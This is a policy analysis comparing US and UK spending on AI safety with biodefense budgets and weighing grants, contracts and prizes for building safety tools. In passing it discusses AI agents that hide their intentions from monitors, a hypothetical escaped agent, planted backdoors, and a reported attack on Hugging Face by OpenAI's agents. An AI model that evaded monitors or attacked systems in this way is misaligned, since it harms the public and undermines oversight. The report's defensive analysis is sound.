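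NSF has funded related research for longer. *Trust Issues*, from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money from NSF's computer science directorate in fiscal 2018 to 2022 went to "trustworthy AI". The analysts hand-sorted a random sample of 100 grant abstracts for each year, counting research on robustness, explaining what models do, fairness and protecting private data as trustworthy AI.

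Only some of that is safety research in the sense AI safety institutes use. Robustness, which includes keeping systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, received about 6 percent of the AI money, and research on explaining models received about 2 percent. With so few abstracts for each year, a 2 percent share could depend on a handful of grants. NSF's dedicated programs, such as Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, together received about $20 million a year, or about 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million for all its AI research.

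These figures predate most of the current AI boom, so they don't reflect what NSF spends now, but they show how a research agency can call trustworthy AI a priority while spending most of its AI budget on other things. The immediate users of NSF's work are other researchers. An AI company may adopt a method years later, but NSF has no duty to make that happen.

ARI wants Congress to fund much more assurance research because companies put more effort into building better models than into proving them safe. It also argues that the research is so difficult that even well-intentioned companies would underinvest in it. Both are plausible reasons for public funding, but they justify larger grants just as well as they justify a mission agency.

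### Do the institutes mainly evaluate?

CAISI's work consists mostly of tests, standards and guidance. UK AISI studies alignment, control and safeguards in its own laboratory and pays outside researchers to do the same. It also gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so that researchers elsewhere can use it and build on it. Critics sometimes say that governments have set up bodies that only measure AI risk, which is roughly accurate for CAISI but unfair to UK AISI.

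The gap appears after the research is done. For example, a university team might win £500,000 from the Alignment Project and invent a monitor for AI agents that works on one open model in a laboratory. Making it reliable on several commercial models could take a team of engineers many rounds of attack and repair, and would probably cost far more than the largest grant.

One possible answer is the Alignment Project, which can connect researchers with private investors who want to support commercial safety products. This would help if AI companies or their customers were ready to pay for the monitor. Investors would be less interested in a tool that mainly protects outsiders, or one that AI companies would rather build themselves. When commercial demand is that weak, BARDA pays for the later stages itself.

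Nobody in the British or American system clearly has the job of writing the requirement, either. The closest thing to one is the October guidance, in which CAISI and its partners tell developers to monitor their agents and test the monitors. But the guidance sets no performance requirement that a supplier could design a product to meet, and it doesn't come with an order from a government department that would install the product.

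UK AISI could still help the university team a lot by trying to defeat the monitor, working with them to improve it, and telling developers how well it worked. If the monitor passed these tests, each AI company would decide for itself whether to pay for the remaining engineering and run it.

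## How do the budgets and staffs compare?

BARDA received $1,050 million for fiscal 2026. CAISI has about $11 million a year, so BARDA's budget is roughly 95 times as large. Part of the difference is that clinical trials and vaccine factories cost far more than tests of AI models. But BARDA's federal staff and their expenses alone cost about $105 million, nearly ten times CAISI's whole budget.

### The latest annual figures

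The best available figures are of different kinds. Those for BARDA, Project BioShield and the Strategic National Stockpile are the final amounts in ASPR's fiscal 2026 operating plan. The figure for DTRA's Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) program is an enacted amount from the Department of War.

NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* gives the administration's request for planetary defense, which was close to the $296.7 million in NASA's final spending plan for fiscal 2024. The figure for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) comes from its accounts and is the gross cost of its operations in fiscal 2025, which can differ from what Congress gave it that year.

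| Body or program | Millions of dollars | Type of figure | Multiple of CAISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTRA | 1,935.5 | Gross cost, fiscal 2025 | 176 |
| BARDA | 1,050 | Final amount, fiscal 2026 | 95 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | Final amount, fiscal 2026 | 91 |
| Project BioShield | 850 | Final amount, fiscal 2026 | 77 |
| NASA planetary defense | 304.2 | Request, fiscal 2026 | 28 |
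| CTR, run by DTRA | 282.8 | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | 26 |
| All AI work at NIST | 56 | Enacted, fiscal 2026 | 5 |
| CAISI, part of NIST | 11 | NIST's base for fiscal 2027 | 1 |

DTRA's total is the least useful comparison for AI safety because it includes support for American nuclear forces and help with attacks on buried targets. CTR is a better match, since nearly all of its work is meant to prevent an attack or an accident.

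UK AISI's Alignment Project has about £27 million in total, or about $35 million at an assumed rate of $1.30 to the pound. If the grantees spend it over three years, that is about $12 million a year, roughly equal to CAISI's annual budget. This is in addition to what UK AISI spends on its own researchers and computers.

### Which number is CAISI's budget?

MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the fiscal 2026 funding agreement provided $55 million for AI research at NIST, including up to $10 million to expand CAISI. President Trump signed it into law on January 23, 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Final FY2026 NASA/NOAA Appropriations Bill Clears Senate, White House is Next* (2026).

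The words "up to" also make the $10 million a ceiling. In an April letter to Congress, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations called it money "allocated" to CAISI, which suggests a fixed sum. They asked for more money for fiscal 2027.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* gives slightly different figures of $56 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and an "existing base" of $11 million for CAISI. NIST doesn't explain either difference. The base is what NIST expects CAISI to have before any increase, so it probably better reflects what the center costs to run. Using $10 million instead would raise BARDA's multiple from 95 to 105.

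The larger figure, $56 million, covers all of NIST's AI work, including guidelines and measurement research that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

### What the money pays for

BARDA spends most of its money outside the government. Its fiscal 2026 budget includes $105 million for staff and expenses, about a tenth of the total. Most of the remaining money, roughly $945 million, presumably pays companies for trials and manufacturing. A single late-stage drug trial can cost more than CAISI will spend in several years.

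NIST's plan for a $16 million increase at CAISI would put $5.1 million, or about a third, into pay and benefits. Contracts and other services would take about $6 million, and equipment, communications and utilities another $3.8 million. Computing doesn't have its own line, and its cost could fall under services, equipment, or communications and utilities.

The increase would create 34 positions. NIST counts them as the equivalent of 25 full-time workers in the first year because it expects some to be vacant for part of that year. The new staff would include five scientists who evaluate AI models and two specialists in offensive hacking, with salaries of about $144,000 or $169,000. AI companies recruit the same kinds of people, so CAISI might struggle to fill the posts even if Congress provided the money.

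NIST measures the effect of the increase by the number of reports on frontier models that CAISI would publish. With the extra money, CAISI would publish eight in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and 12 in fiscal 2029 instead of five. The increase comes to $4 million per additional report in the first year, though the same staff would also do unpublished research and tests. The target looks odd now because CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

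Of the $304.2 million requested for NASA's planetary defense in fiscal 2026, $266.3 million was for one telescope, NEO Surveyor. The remaining $38 million, which had to cover the ground telescopes, the orbit calculations and everything else, is only about three and a half times CAISI's budget.

The telescope also makes the total vary widely from year to year. In the same request, NASA projected $346.3 million for planetary defense in fiscal 2027 and $81 million in fiscal 2028, when most of the work on NEO Surveyor would be over. The planetary defense budget would fall from 31 times CAISI's present budget to seven times in a single year, even though the danger from asteroids would not have changed. Spending on everything except NEO Surveyor would rise from $40.8 million to $44 million.

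NIST's AI programs have the equivalent of 82 full-time workers, or a budget of about $680,000 per worker. NASA's planetary defense office had the equivalent of about three in May 2025, so its 2026 budget request came to roughly $100 million per worker. This 150-fold difference doesn't measure productivity, because NASA's count leaves out the outside teams that do most of the office's work.

The comparison also depends on how much work each budget covers. BARDA's $1,050 million, divided evenly among the 17 official material threats, would be about $62 million per threat, nearly six times CAISI's budget. This calculation is crude because BARDA also prepares for pandemics outside the list, some products work against several threats, and CAISI's budget also covers more than one threat.

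These adjustments all leave CAISI with the smallest budget, but they bring the multiple down from around 100 to somewhere between three and ten.

### What could change in fiscal 2027

The administration asked Congress to cut the biodefense programs and CTR for fiscal 2027, and to more than double CAISI's budget.

| Program | Fiscal 2026, millions | Fiscal 2027 request, millions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
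| BARDA | 1,050 | 654.4 | −38% |
| Project BioShield | 850 | 725 | −15% |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 1,000 | 938.2 | −6% |
| CTR | 282.8 | 221.3 | −22% |
| All AI work at NIST | 56 | 73 | +30% |
| CAISI | 11 | 27 | +145% |

According to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*, about $105 million of BARDA's $395.6 million reduction is money that would move to a new management line, which pays federal salaries and central costs across most of ASPR. BARDA would still have those employees, so the real cut is about $291 million, or 28 percent. The stockpile's staff costs would move to the same line, which probably explains at least part of its reduction too.

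The remaining cut to BARDA is still large and is part of a change in priorities. ASPR's total budget would fall by only about 10 percent, and its Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, apparently to pay for making essential medicines and their ingredients in the United States. That could help in an emergency, but it wouldn't lead to treatments for diseases that have none.

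If Congress accepted both requests, BARDA would have about $759 million, including the relocated salaries, and CAISI would have $27 million. BARDA's budget would fall from 95 times CAISI's to 28 times. More than half of that change would come from CAISI's growth, and the rest from cuts to BARDA.

Congress seems unlikely to accept the administration's proposed cuts as written. Villafranca (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Update*, reports that the House committee's May bill kept NASA's total at $24.4 billion, although the administration had requested $18.8 billion. The bill set aside $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor to keep its launch on schedule.

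The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. The bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $24.9 billion for NASA and $1.1 billion for NIST, about $250 million more for NIST than the administration wanted. It doesn't give separate amounts for CAISI or planetary defense. A bigger NIST budget wouldn't guarantee a bigger one for CAISI, because the administration had asked for CAISI to grow while the rest of NIST shrank.

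None of these amounts was law at the start of December. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits* reports that the House had passed three of the 12 annual spending bills by November 30 and the Senate none. A temporary law that Trump signed on September 2 keeps most agencies at roughly their fiscal 2026 levels until December 11.

Another temporary extension is the most likely outcome, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The White House budget office has asked for one that lasts until March 31, with exceptions for programs that it says can't wait. The exceptions that *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) describes are mainly for defense and NASA's Moon program. Unless Congress makes an exception for CAISI, the center would probably spend half the fiscal year on its old budget. Democrats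 take control of Congress in January, so the final amounts may differ from any current proposal.

### A billion-dollar budget can still fall short

BARDA's budget is far larger than CAISI's but small compared with what federal health agencies think biodefense requires. In a five-year plan published in July 2026, ASPR estimated that medical countermeasures would require $66.9 billion for fiscal 2025 to 2029. If annual funding stayed at the level the president requested for 2026, the agencies would be $33.5 billion short.

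Nearly all of the shortfall is in the late stages of the work:

| Agency | Estimated need, billions | With flat funding, billions | Gap, billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA, including BioShield and pandemic flu | 37.1 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 8.2 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| CDC | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| NIH | 17.1 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| FDA | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

NIH would have almost all the funding it says it needs, while BARDA would have a quarter. More NIH grants for early research would therefore do little to close the gap, and might widen it by giving BARDA more candidates that it couldn't afford to develop.

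ASPR measured the gap against the president's 2026 request, but Congress then provided more than he requested. If BARDA and the stockpile kept their enacted 2026 funding levels through 2029, the gap would shrink by about $2 billion, to $31.5 billion.

The estimate of need deserves more skepticism than the arithmetic. The agencies that would receive the money made the estimate without considering competing priorities. They propose to raise BARDA's funding from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. BARDA is unlikely to find enough good projects, and enough staff to supervise them, to spend more than seven times as much within a year.

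Prashant Yadav, a specialist in medical supply at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* that the plan isn't a coherent program of action, and that the government can't set clear priorities with responsibility spread across several agencies. If Congress provides only half the money, it can't tell what to buy first from a list of everything the agencies would like.

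The biodefense agencies have estimated the cost of the products they think the country needs. NIST's case for expanding CAISI lists the tests the center would run and the reports it would publish, but doesn't estimate the cost of defenses against dangerous AI. Nobody can calculate how far CAISI's $11 million falls short without deciding what the money is supposed to achieve.

### What a spending ratio can show

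Budgets are good evidence of priorities when the same people set them at the same time. In fiscal 2026, Congress put $663.2 million into NIST's budget for individual projects it chose itself, many of them outside the agency. That was 60 times CAISI's base funding in the same law. This comparison shows Congress's priorities better than the one with BARDA, whose budget comes from a different bill and reflects two decades of decisions about anthrax, smallpox and pandemics.

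The administration's 2027 request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, but CAISI's $16 million is the only program increase in it. This suggests that the administration valued the center's work in the spring of 2026, although the White House gave the most sensitive testing to other agencies in June.

A ratio between two budgets can also miss much of the spending on a problem. CAISI's budget doesn't include classified testing at the National Security Agency, DARPA's research on AI assurance, or safety work funded by AI companies. BARDA's budget also leaves out some spending, such as the military's biodefense programs. But private spending is probably a bigger omission for AI, because AI companies have some commercial reasons to make their products safe, while almost nobody except governments buys smallpox drugs.

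How much the government should spend on a risk depends on what the next dollar would accomplish, which the ratio doesn't measure. Suppose one risk causes expected losses of $10 billion a year, and a $100 million program would reduce them by a tenth, or $1 billion. Another risk causes expected losses of $50 billion a year, but the best available $100 million program would reduce them by only a thousandth, or $50 million. The government should fund the first program and decline the second, even though the second risk is five times as large.

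Now suppose that researchers find a better defense against the larger risk, one that would cut losses by 1 percent for the same price. It would prevent $500 million in losses, and the government should fund both defenses. The right ratio between the two budgets has gone from infinity to one, although the risks have stayed the same. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than smallpox therefore can't conclude from BARDA's budget that an AI agency should have a billion dollars. They would also need to show that there are defenses worth buying at that price, or that a smaller program could find some.

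## What can a mission agency do that grants cannot?

A mission agency can commission a particular safety tool, stop paying a team that misses its targets, and keep paying for a successful tool until people use it. An ordinary research grant gives the funder none of these powers, because the grantee owes the funder effort rather than a product. But these powers are only useful once somebody can describe the tool, which nobody can yet do for much of AI safety.

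### Setting a target and stopping

*Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research* (Belenzon and Cioaca, 2021) sets out the practical differences between grants and research contracts. A grant typically has no precise timetable, requires only the recipient's best effort and pays in advance. A research contract has a schedule of milestones and promised deliverables, and the government can tie payments to them. If a contractor promises a monitor that catches 95 percent of forbidden actions but delivers one that catches 60 percent, the agency can refuse to fund the next stage, as BARDA does with drugs. A grant-maker would probably learn of the shortfall from a progress report, and its main sanction would be to reject the team's next application.

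A funder doesn't always need a procurement contract to do this. The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), which the US energy department modeled on DARPA, mostly gives research awards and doesn't buy the results. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site, its staff still review every project's milestones each quarter. They most need the expertise to recognize failure and the right to act on it.

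A mission agency can also pay several teams to work on the same problem and then drop the weaker ones. A grant-maker usually funds even more approaches, but each team picks its own problem and test, so the results are hard to compare. If an agency has three teams each build an AI monitor to the same requirement, it can test all three monitors against the same attacks.

Competitors try harder if the winner can expect a large order. In April 2020 NASA gave SpaceX, Blue Origin and Dynetics a combined $1 billion to start developing a Moon lander. A year later, short of money, it gave a single $2.9 billion contract to SpaceX. Blue Origin then offered to cover up to $2 billion of the costs if it could stay in the competition. A company probably wouldn't make that offer to keep a research grant.

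Belenzon and Cioaca use this case to illustrate a wider pattern among publicly traded American companies. They estimate that an extra $10 million in research contracts led companies to spend another $4.7 million of their own money on research. The effect weakened over the decades as the government increasingly separated research contracts from later purchases. They had to infer the reason for this decline, because federal records don't link a purchase to the research behind it. But if they are right, an AI safety agency that only funded development would lose much of its influence over suppliers.

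### Paying for work that earns no papers

University researchers advance by publishing, and grant panels look for new ideas. A safety tool also needs someone to fix bugs that appear on only one company's servers and to repeat every test when a new model comes out. No journal would publish the results of this retesting, yet it could be more than a full-time job. If retesting a monitor on a new model takes one engineer two weeks, and the companies using it release 30 models a year, the work takes 60 weeks a year.

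An agency can write those weeks into a contract. A grant could cover them in principle, but most grants are too small. The Institute for Progress's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) puts the standard NIH project grant at a total of around $600,000 over three to five years.

Some safety work can't happen in an open laboratory. To test whether a data center can keep out a foreign intelligence service, the testers need to know how that service breaks in, and much of that knowledge is classified. An agency can arrange security clearances for a contractor's staff and forbid them to publish. In 2025 IFP wrote that no AI training data center could yet withstand routine attacks by the most capable hackers. IFP wants the Defense Department to build a secure computing cluster where startups and academics could try out new defenses. Grants could pay for individual experiments, but somebody would have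 to own and guard the cluster after each one ended.

The power grants lack most is the power to buy. A grant-maker can publicize a good tool for monitoring AI agents, but an agency with the authority and money can order it for every federal department that runs them. DARPA has expert managers, but it usually depends on the armed services to buy what it invents. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reports that DARPA tracked results so inconsistently that auditors couldn't reliably say how many of its 150 completed programs had reached military users. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) quotes the auditors' conclusion that DARPA "relegates technology transition to a secondary priority". Some potentially viable technologies went unused because they weren't mature enough for military buyers.

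Having a user at the start seems to help get technology into use. GAO found that half of 44 finished projects in the Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program had reached an acquisition program or another user. Committed support from a military user and technology that was already mature were among the factors that could help a project get that far. Other defense programs set up to move technology into use claimed an average success rate above 70 percent, according to GAO, but about a quarter of the projects had gone to organizations such as test centers for more development.

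Finally, an agency can sign contracts before an emergency. A standing contract with an incident response team settles the price, the secrecy rules and who may enter which systems, so the team can start work the day it is called. As an invented example, suppose the contract costs $5 million a year and an escaped AI agent would do $20 million of damage a day to the public. If the contract saves 30 days of negotiation, it prevents $600 million of damage and pays for itself if such incidents happen more than once in 120 years. The real saving would be smaller because the AI company would start its own response. NSF can also make grants quickly, but a grant to study an incident doesn't give anyone the right to enter a company's servers.

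### One monitor, two routes

Suppose a university team builds a monitor that flags an AI agent's unauthorized actions. The numbers here are illustrative. In the lab, the monitor catches 90 percent of unauthorized actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary ones, which looks good in a paper. But a company whose agents take a million actions a day, ten of them unauthorized, would get nine real alarms and about 10,000 false ones each day. Its security staff would soon switch the monitor off. If the team could cut the false alarms to one in 100,000 ordinary actions, the company would get about ten false alarms a day, and its staff could check every alarm.

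A panel funded the prototype with a $500,000 grant, similar to those of Britain's Alignment Project, because the idea was new. To cut false alarms a thousandfold, the team now needs many ordinary activity logs, but the companies that have them don't share them. The next panel isn't excited by the same idea with fewer mistakes, so the team proposes a new method for catching agents that hide their intentions, wins another $500,000 and writes a second good paper. Then the student who wrote the original code takes a job at an AI company.

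The grants may still lead to a useful product. The student's new employer might rebuild the monitor for its own agents, or investors might back a startup. But neither company would have a duty to share its monitor, and other companies' agents would keep running without it.

A mission agency would start by looking for users. Suppose four AI companies and two government departments agree to supply logs and try any monitor that meets the requirement. The agency can't force the companies to agree, so the project could fail before it begins. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, suggests a consortium of agencies, AI companies and universities under an "other transaction" agreement. The companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would keep the commercial rights to the results, and the government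 could use the results for its own purposes.

The agency's staff then write the requirement. The monitor must catch 90 percent of unauthorized actions with one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary ones, on agents from at least three developers, after a hostile team has spent a month looking for ways around it. In the first stage, three teams get $1 million each. One team's monitor relies on the agents' written reasoning and fails on an agent that writes little down, so the agency drops that team. The other two teams get $4 million each for a year of engineering, and one of them meets the requirement. The agency pays that team $15 million to install the monitor for all six users and maintain it for three years. The total is $26 million.

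| Route and step | Who decides | Who pays | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants: prototype | Review panel | Grant-maker | The idea may not work |
| Grants: fewer false alarms | Review panel | Possibly nobody | The work isn't new enough, and companies keep their logs |
| Grants: installation | Each company | Each company | The monitor may mainly protect outsiders |
| Grants: maintenance | Each company | Each company | Nobody maintains a shared version |
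| Contract: prototypes | Agency staff | Agency | Companies may refuse to take part |
| Contract: fewer false alarms | Agency staff, from test results | Agency | The requirement may be wrong or out of date |
| Contract: installation | Each user | Agency | A company may still decline to run it |
| Contract: maintenance | Agency staff | Agency for three years, then users | Users may not take over the cost |

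The contracts cost $25 million more than the two grants. If the contracts raise the chance of a widely used monitor from 10 percent to 50 percent, they are worthwhile when such a monitor is worth more than $62.5 million to the public ($25 million divided by the 0.4 increase in probability). The $25 million figure slightly overstates the extra cost, because the agency would stop early if the project failed.

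The case for the contracts is much weaker if the companies would probably have finished the monitor anyway. If grants alone had a 45 percent chance of success, the contracts would add only five percentage points, and the monitor would have to be worth $500 million to justify the contracts. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, developers have had strong reasons of their own to watch their agents, so an agency would need to find out what monitoring they already run before it ordered anything.

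### What grants do better

The same $25 million would pay for 50 more grants of $500,000. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of changing how researchers think about AI safety, the chance of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. A wide search like this makes sense when nobody can tell in advance which idea will work, which is still true of much of alignment research. Kraprayoon cites an NSF program of small, fast grants in which more than 10 percent of projects were linked to "transformative" results, although the figure depends heavily on who decides what counts as transformative.

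A grantee can also pursue an unexpected finding. Suppose a team building a monitor to read agents' reasoning discovers that the reasoning often has little to do with what the agents do later. That finding could matter far more than the monitor. A grantee could spend the remaining year on it, but a contractor with a milestone in March would have to improve the monitor's catch rate or renegotiate.

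Small projects rarely justify the overhead of a contract. If writing a requirement, running the tests and handling the legal work costs $300,000 whatever the project's size, that adds 60 percent to the cost of a $500,000 project but only about 1 percent to a $26 million one.

Grants may also leave less room for political direction than a mission agency, whose head sets the target and picks the suppliers. Defenders of peer review value it partly because outside reviewers make it harder for officials to reward their friends. But politics can affect grants too. C3 News Magazine, an opinion magazine, reports that the energy department under Secretary Chris Wright ended 321 awards worth roughly $7.5 billion. Wright argued that the projects had missed milestones, among other failings, while environmental groups accused the administration of undermining innovation. Outsiders need to see the test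 results to tell whether a missed milestone is a good reason to stop a project or just an excuse.

### Evidence from managed programs

ARPA-E offers an unusually good comparison of expert managers with peer review. Its program directors, who serve for about three years, recommend which projects to fund, but outside experts also score every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied the proposals from 2009 to 2015. About half of the funded projects had low review scores. The directors tended to choose proposals that the reviewers disagreed about, particularly if at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. On short-term measures, the low-scoring projects did as well on average as the other funded projects.

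The directors therefore took chances on unusual ideas without visibly worse results. This is weaker evidence against peer review than it may look, because nobody knows how the proposals that reviewers favored but ARPA-E did not fund would have done with its money. One of the two authors is also an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies.

Peer review also has a mixed record. Goldstein and Kearney describe an analysis of nearly 30 years of NIH grants that found better review scores correlated with more publications and citations. Other researchers reanalyzed the data and found that the scores predicted performance only among the top-ranked grants. Another study found that reviewers marked down novel proposals, which weakens the argument that grants are the best way to find new ideas.

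Hands-on management after the award also seems to help, at least by the usual measures. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that ARPA-E's staff often changed projects' timelines and budgets, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. *Fact of the Week* (2018), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, cites a study of federal research awards in which officials worked closely with the recipients. The study found that these awards were 28 percent more likely to produce patents than if they had been grants.

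It's much less clear that good management gets products into use. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They patented at about twice the rate of similar companies but had no detectable advantage in surviving, raising venture capital or finding a buyer. A sample this small could miss a real benefit, and ARPA-E may have picked companies that would have patented more anyway. Still, the result suggests that an AI safety funder could copy DARPA's management and produce better monitors that nobody uses.

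Managers can also do harm by specifying too much. The US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small research awards at once. Its conventional competitions specified the product, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft, while its open competitions let companies propose anything the Air Force might need. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 11.4 percentage points and the chance of venture capital investment by 12 points. Winning a conventional award raised neither, though it did make companies more likely to win more small research awards.

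This suggests that an agency that wants a monitor should specify the catch rate and leave the method to the supplier. But the open awards worked best for companies outside the defense sector, many of which could adapt something they were already developing for private customers. Such awards may work less well for safety tools with no private customers. The comparison also doesn't show whether grants are better than contracts, because winners in both competitions could hope for a later military order.

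None of these studies is about AI safety. Most of them measure success by patents or investment, which would not show whether a monitor can stop an AI agent.

### Between a grant and a contract

According to ExecutiveGov, ARPA-E's directors design programs around particular problems, and about every three years the agency also invites proposals on anything within its mission. Its leaders use these open calls to find solutions they hadn't thought of. An AI safety agency could do the same, and might learn from the proposals that its staff had commissioned the wrong kind of monitor.

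Britain's ARIA also sits between a university funder and a purchaser. The approach of Safeguarded AI, its program on mathematical assurances, suits a problem with a clear goal and an uncertain method, but someone else would have to buy and install the results. Copying DARPA is also difficult. *A New Model for Philanthropy?*, a forum in Issues in Science and Technology, credits DARPA program manager Dan Wattendorf with the vision behind the agency's early work on mRNA vaccines, but notes that governments have had trouble creating similar agencies.

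A focused research organization is a team that a funder sets up to remove one well-defined obstacle, often by building a tool or a dataset. IFP proposes long-term grants of $10 million to $50 million a year for independent research institutions, including these teams. Such a team could hire engineers who don't need to publish, and could probably make the university's monitor reliable. But it couldn't make companies install the monitor, and if the team disbanded afterward, someone else would have to maintain the monitor.

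### Which AI safety tasks suit which instrument

A contract makes sense once someone can write a test that a supplier could fail, and can name the people who will use the product. On that basis, the main tasks sort roughly as follows:

| Task | Suitable instrument | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alignment theory | Grants | Nobody can specify the result |
| Interpretability, or working out how a model reaches its outputs | Mostly grants | Researchers can't reliably test whether an explanation is right |
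| How groups of AI agents behave together | Grants | Researchers are still learning what can go wrong |
| Mathematical safety guarantees | Managed program like ARIA's | The goal is clearer than the method |
| Secure chips and data centers | Staged contracts | Testers can try to break in, and may need classified information |
| Monitoring tools | Staged contracts | Testers can count missed actions and false alarms |
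| Shared test facilities | Long-term operating contract | They have to stay open between projects |
| Incident response | Standing contract | There is no time to negotiate |

The disagreement is mostly about interpretability. IFP wants defense and intelligence agencies to write target product profiles for it, and to offer prizes or purchases for any method that meets them. Because the field doesn't agree on methods, IFP favors paying for results, which wouldn't require the government to pick a method in advance. But an agency can only pay for results it can check, and nobody has a dependable way to check a general explanation of how a large model works.

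An agency could already contract for some narrower tools, such as those for detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior planted in a model that appears only when the model receives a particular signal. The agency could plant 100 backdoors in test models, ask competing teams to find them, and pay the next installment only to teams that found enough.

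## Can prizes and purchase commitments produce AI safety solutions?

Prizes and purchase commitments can probably produce AI safety tools that an outsider knows how to test, such as hardware that resists tampering. They suit alignment research much less well because nobody can yet specify what a winner would have to show. Both methods have worked elsewhere, but in each of the best-documented cases the sponsor could describe the result it wanted.

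### How the payments differ

A prize is a single payment for a finished result, while milestone payments let a developer earn money before the work is finished. An advance market commitment pays for each unit that customers take, up to a promised total. A prize winner can collect the money even if nobody ever uses the invention, but a firm with an advance market commitment has to keep making the product and find people to use it in order to be paid.

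In each case the developer pays for the research first and takes the risk. Suppose a firm would spend K to develop a tamper-resistant device and has probability q of succeeding. If it succeeds, it earns R after paying to make and deliver the product. The firm should enter only if

qR ≥ K.

If K is $20 million and q is 0.25, R must be at least $80 million. A firm would on average make four $20 million attempts for each success, and the reward has to cover all four.

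The prize needed to attract a firm is larger when it has rivals, because the firm can succeed and still not be first. Suppose n firms enter a contest that pays only the first to succeed. Each has an independent 25 percent chance of success, and every firm that succeeds is equally likely to be first. A firm's chance of winning is then (1 − 0.75^n)/n.

| Firms in the contest | Each firm's chance of winning | Smallest prize worth entering for | Chance that somebody succeeds |
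|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | $80 million | 25% |
| 2 | 22% | $91 million | 44% |
| 4 | 17% | $117 million | 68% |
| 10 | 9% | $212 million | 94% |

If four firms chased an $80 million prize, each would spend $20 million for an expected return of less than $14 million, so some would do better to stay out. A larger prize could keep all four in, and more entrants make a success more likely. But however many firms enter, the smallest prize that makes entry worthwhile has an expected payout of $20 million per entrant, exactly what the firms spend, so on average the sponsor still pays for the failed research. The sponsor does avoid having to choose a team in advance, and it pays nothing if every firm fails.

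Waiting also costs money. A firm that discounts future income at 10 percent a year would need about $129 million, not $80 million, if the payment came five years after the spending.

Milestone payments help firms that can't wait until the end to be paid. Suppose the $20 million consists of $8 million for a prototype and $12 million for the finished device, with an even chance of success at each stage. A firm that gives up after a failed prototype expects to spend $14 million, so a final prize of $56 million would be enough. If the sponsor instead pays $12 million for a working prototype, the final prize can fall to $32 million. The sponsor's expected cost is $14 million either way, but the firm has to raise only $8 million itself. However, a quarter of the time the sponsor will pay for a prototype that never becomes a product.

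A purchase commitment deals with a different problem, which economists call hold-up. Once a firm has built its factory, it can't get the money back, and a large buyer can use that to bargain down the price. A firm that expects this will build too small a factory, or none. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model the commitment as a solution in which the buyer binds itself to a price before the firm spends anything. They also find that the best design depends heavily on how far along the product is in development.

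### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to buy vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization then estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The program began in 2009 under Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reviews its first decade.

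Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. The designers tied each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised, because with only a subsidy for each dose, a lone supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, only more slowly. A company that committed to 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. It received this as an extra payment on its early sales, equal to $0.75 a dose when averaged over the 300 million doses in the contract. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, describe the bargain as a premium on the first doses in exchange for cheaper supply over the long term.

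In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year, and both later expanded their commitments. By early 2020 the price had fallen to $2.90, and a new supplier, the Serum Institute of India, was reportedly planning to charge $2. Nearly half of the children in eligible countries received the full course in 2018, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

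Those estimates are for the effect of the vaccines, and it is much harder to estimate how much the commitment added. One pneumococcal vaccine was already on sale in rich countries when the donors made their pledge, and others covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design the program, acknowledge that they have no valid comparison with a world without it.

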